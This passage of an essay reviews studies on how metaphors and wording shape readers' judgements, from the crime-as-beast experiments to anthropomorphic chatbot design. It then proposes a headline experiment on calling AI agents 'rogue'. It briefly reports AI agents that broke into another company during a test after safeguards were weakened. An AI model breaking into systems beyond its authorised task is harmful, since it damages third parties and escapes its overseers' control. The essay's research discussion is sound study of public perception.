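Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested the effect of a single word in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three scenarios and say how far they accepted AI in cars. The choice between these words is a small version of the dispute over human terms, because "trustworthy" is a word for people and "reliable" suits a machine. Hou and colleagues cite the study as another in which wording did not affect judgements overall.

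People also bring their own metaphors to what they read. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked members of the US public for their metaphors for AI, because people often struggle to explain directly what they think of a new technology. Some see AI as a tool for work, some as an assistant or companion they can confide in, and some as a threat to their livelihood that should be restricted. The survey cannot show whether the metaphors produced the opinions or the other way round. But it suggests one reason a few pages of edited text change so little. A reader who already thinks of AI as a thief is unlikely to drop the idea after reading "the model processes" in an article.

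### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change people's minds comes from a study about crime rather than AI. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest mostly proposed social reform.

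A second experiment changed only one word, and the figures were 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus". The word had to describe crime to have an effect, because the two groups gave the same answers when they thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. In a test of which information people would look for next, the metaphor made a difference at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how readers interpret everything after it.

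Few readers noticed the influence. In the first experiment, only 3% named the metaphor as the most important part of the report, while most pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) reported later experiments in which the metaphor affected even people who could not remember which one they had read.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then failed to find the effect in four experiments. They added a version that called crime a "problem", without a metaphor, and in two experiments they asked for people's preferences both before and after reading. All versions moved people towards enforcement by similar amounts, so the shift came from reading about crime rather than from the metaphor. They calculated that they would need 967 readers to detect a small effect, and their last experiment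 had 1,026.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Americans had come to see one of the five policies on offer, neighbourhood watch programmes, more as reform than as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, Americans had rated the programmes at 59 in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's earlier study but at 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had followed the original studies in counting the programmes as enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform, the data from that last experiment showed the expected effect, of about five percentage points.

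Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is risky, because researchers can usually find some classification that favours their theory. Here it reversed the conclusion, since under the old classification the virus readers in the combined data from both laboratories appeared to favour enforcement more than the beast readers did. The new ratings of the policies are a reasonable defence of the change, but a further experiment with 521 readers is better evidence because it left out the ambiguous policy. Given a choice between more police patrols and better education, 61% of the beast group and 53% of the virus group chose patrols.

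Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study*, reported another successful replication with 115 readers, but the evidence is weak. The effect was significant only when they left out the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of policy and used a more lenient test. They also found no overall difference between "crime is a virus" and "crime is like a virus", though with so few readers they could have missed one. If that result holds, adding "like" to a comparison between AI and a virus probably would not make readers more cautious.

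The metaphor probably has a real effect of about five to eight points, less than half of what the first experiments suggested. An effect at the top of that range is roughly 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. Hou and colleagues would have had only about a 50% to 75% chance of detecting an effect that size with their combined groups, so their result does not contradict the research on crime.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked what people would do about a problem, while Hou and colleagues asked mostly what people believed about AI. "Rogue", like "beast", suggests catching or restraining the thing it describes. Headlines also put the word before the story, where Thibodeau and Boroditsky found metaphors most effective. "Rogue" might therefore lead readers to prefer shutting a model down over making its operator secure the network, even if it changed none of the beliefs that Hou and colleagues measured.

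### Systems that speak like people

All these experiments concern the words used to describe a thing. Inie and colleagues call this anthropomorphisation "by description", as when a newspaper writes "ChatGPT thinks". They contrast it with anthropomorphisation "by design", in which the product itself talks or behaves like a person, as when ChatGPT uses "I".

A chatbot's design includes more than its wording. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) points out that people use chatbots through screens that look like messaging apps. The program takes turns, labels its pauses "thinking", and in ChatGPT's case greets people with "Where should we begin?" In January 2026, the notice on Claude's screen that it was AI and could make mistakes was in the smallest type on the page. The paper suggests using the pauses to show animations of how the model produces its answer, but does not test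 whether this changes what users believe.

Macrine (2026) proposes the "Embodied Hijack" hypothesis to explain why design might matter more than description. Throughout human evolution, only living beings with vulnerable bodies could converse fluently and respond to what somebody had just said, so human brains came to treat such behaviour as good evidence of an agent. Language models produce the same signals without a living body, and people respond to them as they would to a person, even when they know they are talking to a machine. The hypothesis predicts that this response will depend on the signals a system gives, whatever people believe about it.

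Older research makes Macrine's hypothesis plausible. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people watched simple shapes move and saw pursuit, fear and escape. In the 1960s, users of the early chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding because of superficial cues in its replies. But neither case shows that belief makes no difference. To test that, researchers could have people read either an accurate or a misleading account of how a system works, then talk to a version that either does or does not use "I" and emotional language. The hypothesis would fail if the account changed people's responses as much as the system's language did.

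Hou and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis, which implies that edited articles should have little effect on readers. But the results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that readers pay more attention to what an article reports than to its verbs, so the hypothesis still needs a separate test.

If Macrine is right, the AP's rule against saying that AI systems "think" or "want" will do little for people who talk to chatbots every day. Macrine proposes changing the interface instead of educating users, which puts the responsibility on companies rather than editors. A style guide could still affect what readers believe about events they know only from the news. Almost nobody talked to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so most people's impressions of them came only from news reports.

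Macrine's hypothesis also suggests that style guides could ask reporters to state what prompted any machine-written text they quote. Reporters often quote such text, which passes the system's own signals on to readers. An article that avoids "giddy" but prints an agent's "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" may leave much the same impression. It is uncertain whether such a note would work, because the hypothesis implies that explanations do little to counter these signals.

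### An experiment on "rogue"

Researchers could settle much of the dispute over "rogue" and "unauthorised action" with one experiment. Readers would see a short news story about an attack like the one in July, under one of three headlines:

- "AI agents go rogue and break into another company"
- "AI agents break into another company in unauthorised action"
- "AI agents break into another company during a test"

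The opening sentence would repeat the headline's wording. Half of the readers in each group would also learn that the company had weakened the safeguards and left open a route to the internet. This would separate the effect of the word "rogue" from the effect of leaving out what people did.

The researchers would then ask readers to divide 100 points of responsibility among the company, its staff, the agents and the victim, and to choose between remedies such as securing the network, retraining the model and shutting it down. Thibodeau and Boroditsky warned that even "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast", because the two words also differ in vividness and severity. "Unauthorised" is not neutral either, since it suggests a breach of rules. The researchers would therefore also ask questions with correct answers, such as whether the agents were pursuing their assigned task or an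 aim of their own. The answers would show which headline leaves readers better informed, even if neither is neutral.

| Result | What it would mean for editors |
|---|---|
| "Rogue" reduces blame of the company even when the story describes the company's decisions | The word itself excuses the company, so they should replace it |
| "Rogue" reduces blame only when the story omits those decisions | Including the decisions matters more than removing the word |
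| "Rogue" leaves blame unchanged, but more readers think the agents had their own aim | The word misleads readers about intent, though it does not protect the company |
| The wordings differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations on every question | They can choose on other grounds, such as length or accuracy |

To detect a difference of 0.1 between any two headlines, the experiment would need about 1,570 readers for each, or roughly 4,700 in all. Testing whether the company's decisions cancel the effect of the word means comparing that effect between the two versions of the story. With two headlines, detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effects takes four times as many readers as detecting the same difference between the headlines. With 4,700 readers, the experiment could distinguish the first two rows of the table only if the effect of "rogue" differed between the versions by about 0.2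 or more.

To guard against a dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch programmes, a separate group should first rate how far each remedy targets the company or the agents, and the researchers should publish that classification before collecting any answers. They should also invite some readers back after several weeks of similar headlines, because an experiment with a single story cannot measure the effect of reading about rogue AI every day.
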